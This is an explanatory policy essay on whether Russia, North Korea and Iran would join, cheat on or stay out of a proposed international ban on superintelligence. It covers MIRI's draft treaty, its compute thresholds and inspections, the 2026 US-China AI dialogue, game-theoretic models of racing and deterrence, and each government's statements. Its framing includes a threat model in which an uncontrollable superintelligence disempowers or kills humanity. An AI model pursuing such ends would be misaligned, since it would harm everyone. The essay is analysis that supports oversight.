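# Russia, North Korea and Iran as potential holdouts from a superintelligence ban

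## What would a superintelligence ban forbid, and what could a state do instead of joining?

A superintelligence ban is a proposed international agreement under which states would forbid training and research that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Proposals usually start with the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading AI systems, and other states would join later. Sceptics most often name Russia, North Korea and Iran as likely to refuse, cheat, or take advantage while others hold back. All three have weak AI industries and few advanced chips, so how much their refusal would matter depends on how much progress a determined state could make with so few resources.

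Supporters of a ban (or halt) mainly fear that people could not control a superintelligence. Training shapes an AI system's goals, rather than developers writing them line by line, and nobody can yet reliably check the result. Supporters think a superintelligence with the wrong goals could disempower or kill everyone, whichever country built it. On that view, a single holdout, meaning a state that does not join, could in principle cause this catastrophe even if every other state complied.

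*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, though that developer need not be in Russia, North Korea or Iran. Both estimates are for catching up with the most advanced AI of 2025. According to the paper, it is unclear how much longer it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

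### The MIRI draft

The four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades. Their report includes a full treaty text, which makes it the most detailed draft of a ban so far. MIRI's *Summary*, which followed in May 2026, condenses the treaty's fifteen articles into a few pages. Signatories would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone under their jurisdiction try. Most of the other articles set out how to verify this.

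Software is hard to monitor, so MIRI's plan relies mainly on monitoring hardware. Training a modern AI system means adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it performs well. This takes enormous computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Few companies can make these chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

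Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^24 FLOP is a 1 followed by 24 zeros, a hundred times as much as 10^22. Engineers usually measure hardware against Nvidia's H100 chip, which has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents can do the work of 16 H100s, whatever chips it contains.

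The table gives the draft's main limits. The last column is a rough estimate of how long 16 H100s would take to reach each limit, assuming each chip runs at half its peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. Lower-precision arithmetic could roughly halve these times.

| Limit | Rule above the limit | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, any training run | Needs approval; inspectors monitor the run | About two weeks |
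| 10^23 FLOP, post-training | Prohibited | About five months |
| 10^24 FLOP, any training run | Prohibited | About four years |
| 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Owner must move the chips to a monitored facility | n/a |

Post-training is further training of a model that already works, for example to improve its reasoning. The lower limit for post-training makes sense because a developer can start from someone else's model and skip the most expensive stage. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are free to download.

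The calculation shows that the limit on clusters and the limits on training serve different purposes. A laboratory with the largest unmonitored cluster would need years to reach the prohibited level of training, but could pass the monitoring threshold in two weeks. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Linking many small clusters over the internet could get around the cluster limit, so the draft would restrict research on distributed training, among other fields.

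These limits are strict by industry standards. According to Scher and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the draft would forbid training either again. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP, and by 2025 about 30 had done so. People could keep using current AI that the coalition considers safe. Scher and colleagues set the limits this low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better algorithms and data keep raising what a given amount of compute can achieve. By the time a treaty took effect, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might be much more capable than one trained with the same amount today.

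That second reason also explains why the draft restricts research as well as chips. Better algorithms can reach the same capability with less compute, which would gradually weaken any fixed limit. Signatories would have to control or prohibit research that moves general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, sharply cuts the compute it needs, or makes AI chips more efficient. Medical diagnosis, industrial automation and other narrow uses would stay legal. Policing research is much harder than counting chips. MIRI's proposed tools include interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers, which work best in countries where scientists can safely report on the government and would probably not work in North Korea.

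An Executive Council would govern the agreement by unanimous consent. Its first, and perhaps only, members would be the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips, examine training runs and update the limits as methods improve. American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve any training run in the monitored range. Any signatory could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a facility it suspects. A state could leave after giving twelve months' notice, during which the others could act to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

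A state that joins later would open its large computing facilities to inspectors working under rules that Washington and Beijing can change but it cannot. Scher and colleagues defend a small council because fewer members can decide faster, and they expect it might later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. They also acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, which would trouble any government, probably most of all one that runs military and civilian computing side by side.

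The report is brief and optimistic about whether other states would accept a ban. The authors expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all of them by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing economic sanctions where those rewards fail. The draft also allows force as a last resort. This is a judgement about American and Chinese influence in general, and in the main argument the authors do not test it against Russia, North Korea and Iran, the three states with the most practice at resisting American pressure.

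### Where politics stands

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet. The idea has some public support. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly backs it.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back his company's development that month. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) mentions commitments from other leaders. These steps fall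 well short of a ban, because a company can reverse its own slowdown at any time and its promise binds no government.

Governments did less. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI that month as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington a few days later, the two sides announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would count. President Trump had told reporters that month that "whoever wins with AI wins".

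Before the next exchange, due in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the plan contained no commitment to slow development. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

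Bessent described a more specific result. He told CNBC that the two presidents agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Neither result limits AI training.

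In MIRI's account of how a ban might come about, the United States and China would first promise not to use AI for acts such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking their own chips. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, disclose what their most powerful systems can do, and give notice of major training runs. Only after that would they negotiate limits, with other countries joining later. The incident channel resembles one of these steps. Most of the others have not begun, and the Shenzhen meeting produced no agreement on superintelligence for Russia, North Korea and Iran to accept or refuse.

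### Two meanings of "super intelligence"

News about these talks is easy to misread because the US government has used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general since September 2026. Trump coined the name after posting on social media that he disliked the word "AI".

The White House says that China agreed to the new name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese texts do not use it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text on the deal, which announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese text, which announces an "AI Dialogue". The Russian state outlet Sputnik added to the confusion in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by spelling out Bessent's "SI" as "superintelligence".

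Because of this difference, Trump's report that he and Xi talked about SI is not evidence that they discussed AI that outmatches humans at everything. Similarly, BigGo Finance quotes him as opposing "strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI", but that is a refusal to regulate AI heavily and doesn't show what he would think of a narrower ban on superintelligence itself.

### Five courses open to a state

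If a ban did come into force, a government outside the founding pair could do one of five things. The examples are hypothetical.

1. Join and comply: Iran signs, moves its larger clusters into monitored facilities and admits the inspectors.
2. Join and cheat: Russia signs and declares its civilian data centres, then trains a model past 10^24 FLOP at a hidden military site.
3. Stay out but do nothing dangerous: North Korea refuses to sign, and uses its chips only to run existing models.
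4. Stay out and race: Iran refuses to sign and smuggles in chips for a training run that the signatories have forbidden.
5. Obstruct the agreement: Russia vetoes a United Nations resolution against a state that is building superintelligence.

A state that joins the ban and cheats is a covert violator, while one that stays out but does not race to build superintelligence is a free-rider, since it enjoys the safety of a halt without accepting the limits or sacrifices. A free-rider does little direct harm, but signatories may resent making sacrifices that protect it. They also cannot easily tell it from a state that is racing, because neither admits inspectors. A government that would like to race but cannot get the chips is harder still to identify, because for now it behaves like a harmless one.

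A state could also join the ban and obstruct it from inside. MIRI's proposed council would decide by unanimity, so if the founders gave Russia a seat to win its signature, they would also give it a veto over inspections and amendments. None of these choices is permanent, because members would have the right to withdraw.

### What the word "revisionist" hides

Writers on international relations call a state revisionist if it wants to change the existing distribution of power or the rules that support it. Russia is trying to take territory from Ukraine by force. North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of the Security Council, and Iran has supplied weapons to groups that fight Israel and oppose the American presence in the Middle East. Such governments would plausibly see a halt led by Washington and Beijing as another rule made by others, or see the restraint of stronger rivals as an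 opportunity.

Calling a state "revisionist" does not settle whether a ban could be in its interest. The 2017 US National Security Strategy used that label for Russia and China, and called North Korea and Iran "rogue" states. Every plan that makes China a founder of the ban therefore assumes that a state Washington has called revisionist can find a ban in its interest.

The three states are in very different positions. Russia is one of the world's three biggest nuclear powers (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*), and its permanent seat on the UN Security Council lets it block any binding resolution there. North Korea has no such seat and a far smaller arsenal, but that arsenal still makes attacking it very dangerous. Iran has no nuclear weapons. Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025 and went to war with it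 again in 2026.

The likely founders of a halt also treat them differently. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Two months later they met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, the first face-to-face meeting of the three countries' leaders according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). The three issued a joint declaration on subjects that included nuclear risk and reform of the United Nations.

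## Would a state that is behind in AI gain or lose from a halt?

Russia, North Korea and Iran have almost no chance of winning an open race to superintelligence against the United States and China. They would give up less in a halt than the ban's founders would, and they would avoid facing a rival with superintelligence. But a state can get most of that benefit without signing, and if others hold back, it might gain an opportunity it doesn't have today.

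### The case for joining

A state without leading AI developers gives up little by joining, since MIRI's draft, written by Scher and colleagues, would still allow safe uses of existing AI. It might lose more by staying out, because Article I allows only members to own or operate the AI chips that could lead to superintelligence. The United States already restricts chip sales to Russia, North Korea and Iran, so the added threat is that China would also refuse to sell to them.

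A halt would stop the leaders from pulling further ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that at most one side can win a race. A state as far behind as Russia, North Korea or Iran should expect to lose. Without a halt, it would probably face a superintelligence controlled by Washington, by Beijing or by nobody. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in anyone building a superintelligence, itself included, because the system could overpower any government's security forces. Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban.

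Nuclear states that are behind in AI have a further reason to favour a halt. Deterrence works because an attacker cannot destroy all of the other side's weapons in a first strike. Submarines are hard to find, launchers move around on land, and missile defences can stop only a few warheads. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how superintelligence might locate the submarines and mobile launchers, and run a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived the first strike. The state that controlled it could then attack without fear of retaliation.

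The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, according to Rendall and colleagues, because he thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods and even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Other analysts expect spies to wipe out any lead quickly. But a government with nuclear weapons cannot count on Fearon being right, and Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of such methods could itself make states quick to fire in a crisis. They also warn that weaker states losing ground might let AI make launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions, and a halt would remove much of the reason to automate them further.

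Iran has no nuclear deterrent to lose, but a state ahead in AI could still gain what Hendrycks and colleagues call "subnuclear dominance" over it. Their examples include new generations of drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Without nuclear weapons, Iran would have less to threaten in return.

If the United States and China stop, Russian submarines stay hidden whether or not Russia joins. The case for joining therefore depends on refusal either harming Russia or putting the halt at risk.

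### The case for staying out

Most obviously, a holdout could gain time. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model of two states that each choose to race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both sides lose C in a catastrophe. If a state races and wins, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

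Under some conditions the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome they call "Subversion". The leader fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake a cautious rival. If the leader is pausing, the laggard prefers to pause too only when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1

Here P is the leader's chance of winning if both sides make the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), a state far behind (P close to 1) pauses only if it thinks a catastrophe is at least 4.2 times as bad as victory is good. For a state level with its rival, the threshold is 1.6. A state that is further behind is more willing to gamble because it has less to lose by upsetting the existing order. Sharing the benefits of AI would make it more willing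 to pause. If W falls to 0.7, the threshold for a state far behind drops to 2.6.

The model probably exaggerates how tempting it would be for Russia, North Korea and Iran to race. If both sides pause in the model, one of them, almost always the leader, still goes on to build superintelligence safely. Under a long ban nobody would build it, so a laggard that complied would keep its present position. The model also leaves out sanctions and airstrikes, and in it any laggard can improve its odds by racing, however few chips it has. However, Roussel and colleagues expect that pausing would be rational less often in a version with more than two states.

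A holdout would also have to consider how the ban's founders might respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models agreements in which the first side to defect gains an advantage but restarts the race. A state that is behind should fear a restart more than any other state. If a Russian project convinced Washington and Beijing that the halt had failed, they could resume development with far more chips than Russia, which would likely lose the race.

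Secrecy is a stronger reason to stay out of a halt. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that any arms-control deal needs monitoring that reveals enough to catch cheating but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. Sometimes no amount of monitoring does both, so even a deal that would benefit everyone fails.

Iraq's situation after the Gulf War was close to that of Iran and North Korea. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it did so because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it, not because it had forbidden weapons to hide. The obstruction kept other governments suspicious and contributed to the 2003 invasion. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly avoided this problem by limiting weapons that each side could monitor without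 the other's help.

AI chips are harder to monitor in that way. MIRI's draft would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to them. A state with few chips could put them all in one civilian building and keep inspectors away from its army. But inspectors would also want to check for undeclared chips, and they could only do that by searching the places the state most wants to hide. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and adds that some arms-control agreements rest partly on each side accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, whereas a race that could end in a lasting monopoly might give states no comparable reason for restraint.

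A government can also demand concessions in return for signing. The more the ban's founders fear superintelligence, the more they should be willing to concede for wider membership. North Korea could ask for sanctions relief, Iran for a guarantee against attack, and Russia for acceptance of its gains in Ukraine. A state with this motive would refuse at first and join later, so an early refusal would be weak evidence of its final position. It would also want to exaggerate its AI capabilities, since other states would offer little for the restraint of a state that cannot build anything dangerous.

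Finally, joining a halt could mean accepting a lower rank. MIRI's two-member council could invite other states to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they would have no vote. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because Russia and China oppose any stability that preserves the status quo. If this were true of China, there would be no halt to join, but the argument is more plausible as a warning about Russia.

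A superintelligence ban would be less unequal than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which let five states keep their nuclear weapons and asked all others to go without. The ban would apply to its founders too, although they would keep their lead in existing AI and in chips. A government that objects to this inequality should also consider the inequality that a Chinese or American superintelligence would create.

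### MIRI's "race to suicide"

MIRI thinks these motives would stop mattering to any leader who understood the danger. Its best-known statement of this view is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A page on the book's website, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, calls AI development "a race to suicide". The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence.
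2. Whoever builds one will therefore die along with everyone else.
3. Leaders don't want to die, even those who break international law.
4. A leader who understands this will not build one, and will help stop others.

The page gives the example of North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but hasn't used them, because it knows that nobody wins a nuclear war.

The conclusion follows if the first two steps are right, but North Korea is an awkward example. Its government gained security by building and owning the bomb, but a superintelligence ban forbids building the technology. To apply the lesson, a leader has to accept that superintelligence can't be built and then stored safely, as a nuclear weapon can. An optimist would dispute that, whereas the effects of a nuclear strike are well known.

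If Anyone Builds It accepts that some state might be reckless enough to build an AI that had a 95 percent chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. MIRI thinks the real odds are far worse, but it relies on deterrence for leaders who remain unconvinced. An alliance of states that feared for their survival would make clear that it would treat an attempt as a threat to their lives. The hypothetical alliance includes Russia, which suggests that MIRI sees Moscow as a possible enforcer as well as a possible holdout.

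The three leaderships would have to be more pessimistic than most experts to share MIRI's belief. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at everything.

The behaviour of AI companies is also discouraging, because it shows that believing AI poses a serious risk doesn't stop everyone from building it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and his company still went on building more capable models before its recent slowdown. But Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has explained his part in the race by saying it would happen without him. That excuse would be much weaker during a halt, because the leading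 developers would have stopped.

There is little public evidence of what Vladimir Putin, Kim Jong Un or Iran's leaders privately believe about superintelligence, and official statements are unreliable because governments write them partly for foreign audiences. All three governments have reasons to distrust a warning from Washington, since it would come with a request to give something up. A warning from Beijing might be more persuasive, at least in Moscow and Pyongyang. The halt itself would be the most convincing evidence of danger. If the United States and China stopped their most valuable industry from advancing, other governments would have to ask why. Some would conclude that the danger was real, while others might suspect a deal to keep other countries behind.

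These leaders seem more likely to come to believe that superintelligence poses a serious risk than that it would mean near-certain death. Whether that belief would be enough for them to support a halt depends on how they weigh what they would gain and lose from it.

### When would the gamble pay?

Suppose a leader is deciding whether to start a project to build superintelligence during a halt. Five quantities matter:

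- q is the chance of finishing before someone stops the project.
- p is the chance, in the leader's own opinion, that a finished superintelligence causes a catastrophe.
- G is the gain if it works as intended.
- L is the loss if it causes a catastrophe.
- c is the expected punishment for trying.

The attempt looks worthwhile if

q[(1 − p)G − pL] > c

The part in square brackets is the average result of finishing. If G = 100 and L = 1,000, the leader thinks a catastrophe is ten times as bad as success is good, and the average result is 100 − 1,100p. This falls to zero when p is 1/11, or about 9 percent. A leader who believes the risk is higher than that should refuse to finish even if nobody threatens punishment.

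| Believed chance of catastrophe (p) | Average result of finishing | Expected gain if q = 1% | Expected gain if q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 0.89 | 44.5 |
| 5% | 45 | 0.45 | 22.5 |
| 10% | −10 | −0.10 | −5 |
| 15% | −65 | −0.65 | −32.5 |

MIRI's hypothetical gambler, a leader who believes in a 5 percent risk, would expect to gain 0.45 from a project with a 1 percent chance of finishing, which is less than half a percent of the prize. A 10 percent chance of a penalty worth 5 would outweigh that gain. If the project had an even chance of finishing, the leader would expect to gain 22.5, and the signatories would have to threaten a penalty fifty times as large to outweigh it.

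A low chance of finishing weakens a leader's reason to build superintelligence, but doesn't remove it if the leader expects to control the result. A leader who expects catastrophe has no reason to build it even if success is certain. Deterring a weak state may therefore be easy, but the signatories would still have to do it. If MIRI is right that a finished superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, a project with a 1 percent chance of finishing carries nearly a 1 percent chance of extinction.

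The 9 percent threshold depends on the ratio of L to G, and leaders could disagree widely about that ratio. Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples from the nuclear age. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three in a million chance of igniting the atmosphere. In this model, that limit implies that catastrophe is over 300,000 times as bad as success is good. By contrast, the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" treats defeat as worse than the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that similar thinking could lead officials in an AI race to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

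Desperation could have the same effect. A leader who cares mainly about himself and expects to lose power and be killed has less to lose from a catastrophe. If L falls from 1,000 to 100, the threshold rises from 9 to 50 percent. A leader who thinks the signatories are cheating would also be harder to deter, since refraining would not remove the danger.

The formula leaves out gains that don't depend on finishing. A national AI project can bring prestige at home from the day it starts, and a government might also start one to have something to trade away in negotiations. Either gain could make a hopeless project worthwhile. A state might also break the training limits to get better cyberweapons without wanting superintelligence, so the 5 percent wouldn't affect its leader's decision.

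Subordinates who fear their leader have reason to exaggerate their progress and play down the risk, which raises the leader's estimate of q and lowers the estimate of p. The signatories would then have to deter a leader who believes the project could succeed, even if it has no chance.

### Whose restraint does a halt need?

Even a state that gains nothing by racing may refuse to help maintain a halt. The safety that a halt provides is what economists call a public good, because one country's benefit leaves no less for others and nobody can stop a country from benefiting. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett explains that countries are tempted to let others provide such goods, and that no world government can make them contribute.

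How much one free-rider matters depends on how individual contributions add up. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007), describes three kinds of public good:

- Total effort: slowing climate change depends on the sum of everyone's emission cuts, so small countries such as Monaco hardly matter.
- Weakest link: wiping out polio requires every country's cooperation, because one failure can leave the disease in circulation.
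- Best single effort: one capable country could build a system to deflect an asteroid and protect everyone.

A superintelligence ban looks like a weakest-link good, but only among states able to build superintelligence, since any one of them could ruin the ban for everyone. If five states had that ability, the halt would be only as strong as the restraint of the least restrained one. A sixth state without the necessary chips or skills would add little by signing and do little harm by refusing, unless it sheltered or supplied someone else's project. Polio eradication, by contrast, needs every country, because even the poorest can harbour the virus. Better algorithms could also let more states build superintelligence over time, including some whose refusal would do little harm now.

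This distinction affects how much free-riding the founders should expect. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found experimental support for the theory that people free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot ones. Anyone who fails to contribute to a weakest-link good loses it too, which would explain the result. A state able to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to hold back if it feared the technology, but would see nothing to lose if it did not. A state unable to build it would know that the halt survives without its help, and could free-ride safely.

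A ban would also require states to refrain from something, and Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* covers agreements of this kind in a separate chapter, "Mutual restraint". Eradicating polio requires every government to run vaccination campaigns, but a state that cannot build superintelligence gives up nothing by not building it, so the ban's founders would mostly ask such a state to prove that it is not doing so.

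Barrett's work also explains why the founders could not enforce a halt simply by threatening to end it. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods paper, he writes that a threat works only if it is severe and credible. A threat is credible if the states making it would be better off carrying it out. Two countries that share a polluted lake can each credibly threaten to stop cleaning it. But when the United States stayed out of the Kyoto climate treaty, other countries implemented it anyway. Similarly, Washington and Beijing could hardly resume work on a technology they believed might kill everyone just because North Korea had refused to sign.

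Rewards and separate penalties are more promising. Barrett expects that when countries differ greatly, some will have to compensate others for contributing. He also shows that a country which values an all-or-nothing good highly enough may pay for it alone. The ozone treaty penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them, and Anomaly argues that this solved the free-rider problem. Trade restrictions would have less effect on states already under heavy sanctions, particularly if China kept trading with them, though as a founder of the ban China could threaten to stop.

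### Russia, North Korea and Iran

Russia is the most likely of the three to undermine a ban, because it has the largest technical base, but it would also gain a great deal from a halt. Its status depends heavily on a nuclear arsenal that a rival's superintelligence might neutralise. Russia cannot expect to win a race to superintelligence, so a Russian government that saw its interests clearly should want the United States and China to stop.

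Russia's main objections would be to inspections and to its rank. A year after invading Ukraine, it suspended its participation in the transparency process of New START, its nuclear treaty with the United States, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. It would be unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors at sites that also serve the war. Moscow is also used to negotiating arms control as Washington's equal, and would probably ask for a vote on the council, which the founders might have to offer. Of the three states, Russia has the best chance of finishing a superintelligence project and so the most temptation to try, but its arsenal makes attacking it extremely dangerous. Because the threat of punishment is least reliable against Russia, persuasion and concessions matter more than they would for a weaker state.

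North Korea also has a nuclear deterrent to protect, and a small arsenal is easier to find and destroy than a large one. It would gain as much from a halt as almost any state, and would get nearly all of the benefit without signing. Inspections would be harder for its government to accept than for most, because it depends on controlling what outsiders see and what its own people hear. Its chance of building superintelligence seems very small, so even a leader who put the risk from it at 5 percent would gain little by trying. North Korea would most likely refuse to sign, run existing AI models, and demand large concessions to change its position. China, its main trading partner, could probably persuade it to settle for less.

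Iran would gain protection from AI-enabled attacks, but it has no nuclear arsenal for a halt to preserve. Of the three states, it faces the greatest risk of punishment, since the United States and Israel have already bombed its nuclear sites. If its leaders weighed the odds calmly, they would see little point in starting a superintelligence project that they were unlikely to finish and that could well bring on another war.

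Iran's leaders may not weigh the gains and losses of a halt calmly. Their government has fought two wars in two years and may fear that a third would end it, so it has less to lose and more to gain from a potentially decisive weapon. Like Saddam Hussein, it also has reason to fear inspectors, because an air force could use a list of its computing sites to plan an attack. A promise not to attack Iran would address both fears, and would probably do more to persuade it to sign than access to AI, but only if Tehran believed the promise.

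## What have the three governments said and voted for on limits to AI?

In theory, Russia, North Korea and Iran would all gain something from a halt. Their statements and votes give less reason to expect their support, but most concern who should write the rules for AI, who should have access to chips, and whether armies may use weapons that choose their own targets. Nobody has yet asked these governments to accept a ban on superintelligence, so their record is only indirect evidence of how they would respond.

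### Putin on AI and treaties

Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever leads in AI would rule the world. He added that he wouldn't want anyone to have a monopoly on it.

Putin's interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson in February 2024 was more encouraging for supporters of a halt. Putin pointed out that nuclear states began to negotiate once they realised that careless use of their weapons could drive humanity to extinction. He said that nobody could stop research on AI or genetics for now, but that once people recognised a threat from uncontrolled development, it would be time for an international agreement to regulate it.

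Putin accepted that a treaty might one day be necessary, but the nuclear comparison is imperfect. The superpowers negotiated limits on nuclear weapons after they had built and tested them, and they kept thousands. A halt on superintelligence would have to begin before anyone had built it, while the danger was still a forecast, so a leader who waits to feel the threat might act too late. Putin also spoke of regulating AI, which could mean much less than stopping its development.

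By late 2026 he was more concerned with Russia's independence in AI. On 26 November he spoke at AI Journey, a conference run by Sber, Russia's largest bank. According to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), he argued that Russia must decide for itself what safety, quality and behaviour to require of its foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products are built on. He did not want Russia to be in a position where someone "presses a button" and everything stops working. He acknowledged that incidents involving AI were increasing and that AI could become a more powerful weapon. But he opposed "excessive prohibitions" and attempts to block technologies, which he said "just cannot be done".

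Putin made that last remark while discussing how to protect Russia's infrastructure, citizens and businesses, so he probably had domestic rules in mind. Still, if he thinks nobody can block a technology, he is unlikely to expect much from a treaty banning superintelligence.

Putin's demand that Russia set its own requirements is a bigger obstacle, because MIRI's draft would leave those decisions to Washington and Beijing. A state that relied on those two governments for chips would also give them something close to the button Putin fears.

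The same speech suggests that Russia might not find it very hard to give up developing frontier AI. Putin said that the most advanced models kept getting more expensive, that their commercial success was uncertain, and that banks lending to such projects were taking a risk. He also said that having the latest generation of AI does not guarantee technological superiority. This is very different from what he told the schoolchildren in 2017. He may believe it, or he may be making the best of Russia's position. Either way, he has already described frontier AI as a doubtful investment, which would make it easier to explain to Russians why their country was giving it up.

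Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, said in October that the government would decide when sensitive sectors, including critical infrastructure, may use only Russian AI models, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Песков констатировал стремление ряда стран к использованию ИИ в качестве оружия* (2026). The newspaper also reported that Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said on 14 October, before a meeting on cybersecurity, that several states were trying to turn AI into a weapon and that Russia had to be ready. He also said that AI does a lot of good and that Russia should not give it up.

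Peskov's warning could support a case for or against a halt, since a government that fears other countries' military AI has reason both to want everyone to stop and to build its own. Russia is already developing military AI; in July, RT's *Алимов назвал настораживающей концентрацию 90% ИИ-мощностей в двух странах* (2026) mentioned that Defence Minister Andrei Belousov had described work to bring AI into air defence, with results due by November.

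### The foreign ministry's complaint

Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov, who speaks for Russia on AI diplomacy, said on 8 July 2026 that it was alarming that the United States and China had 90 percent of the world's AI capacity. RT quotes him as saying that it was extremely difficult in those conditions to talk about building an equal and comprehensive system of international cooperation.

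The next day, at a UN meeting on AI in Geneva, he said that AI should not serve only a narrow circle of privileged states and corporations. He wanted governments to discuss AI at the UN rather than in "closed formats", because he said only the UN could guarantee the sovereign equality of states and non-interference in their internal affairs (RIA Novosti's *Отдельные страны и компании не должны монополизировать ИИ, заявили в МИД* (2026)).

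If Washington and Beijing negotiated a halt alone, the talks would be a closed format run by the two countries Alimov named. But Russia does not object to every small meeting. Four months later, Putin attended the three-way summit in Shenzhen. Moscow may care more about being included than about whether a format is closed.

Alimov's remarks at a conference in Shanghai that month are more of a problem for a halt. He said Russia would not accept attempts by "some capitals" to impose their standards or use sanctions to deny developing countries the training data, computing power, hardware and software they need to build their own models. He compared some countries' technology policy to the East India Companies, which he said had robbed the world for centuries and removed anyone in their way (RIA Novosti's *В МИД высказались о попытках помешать странам развиваться в области ИИ* (2026)).

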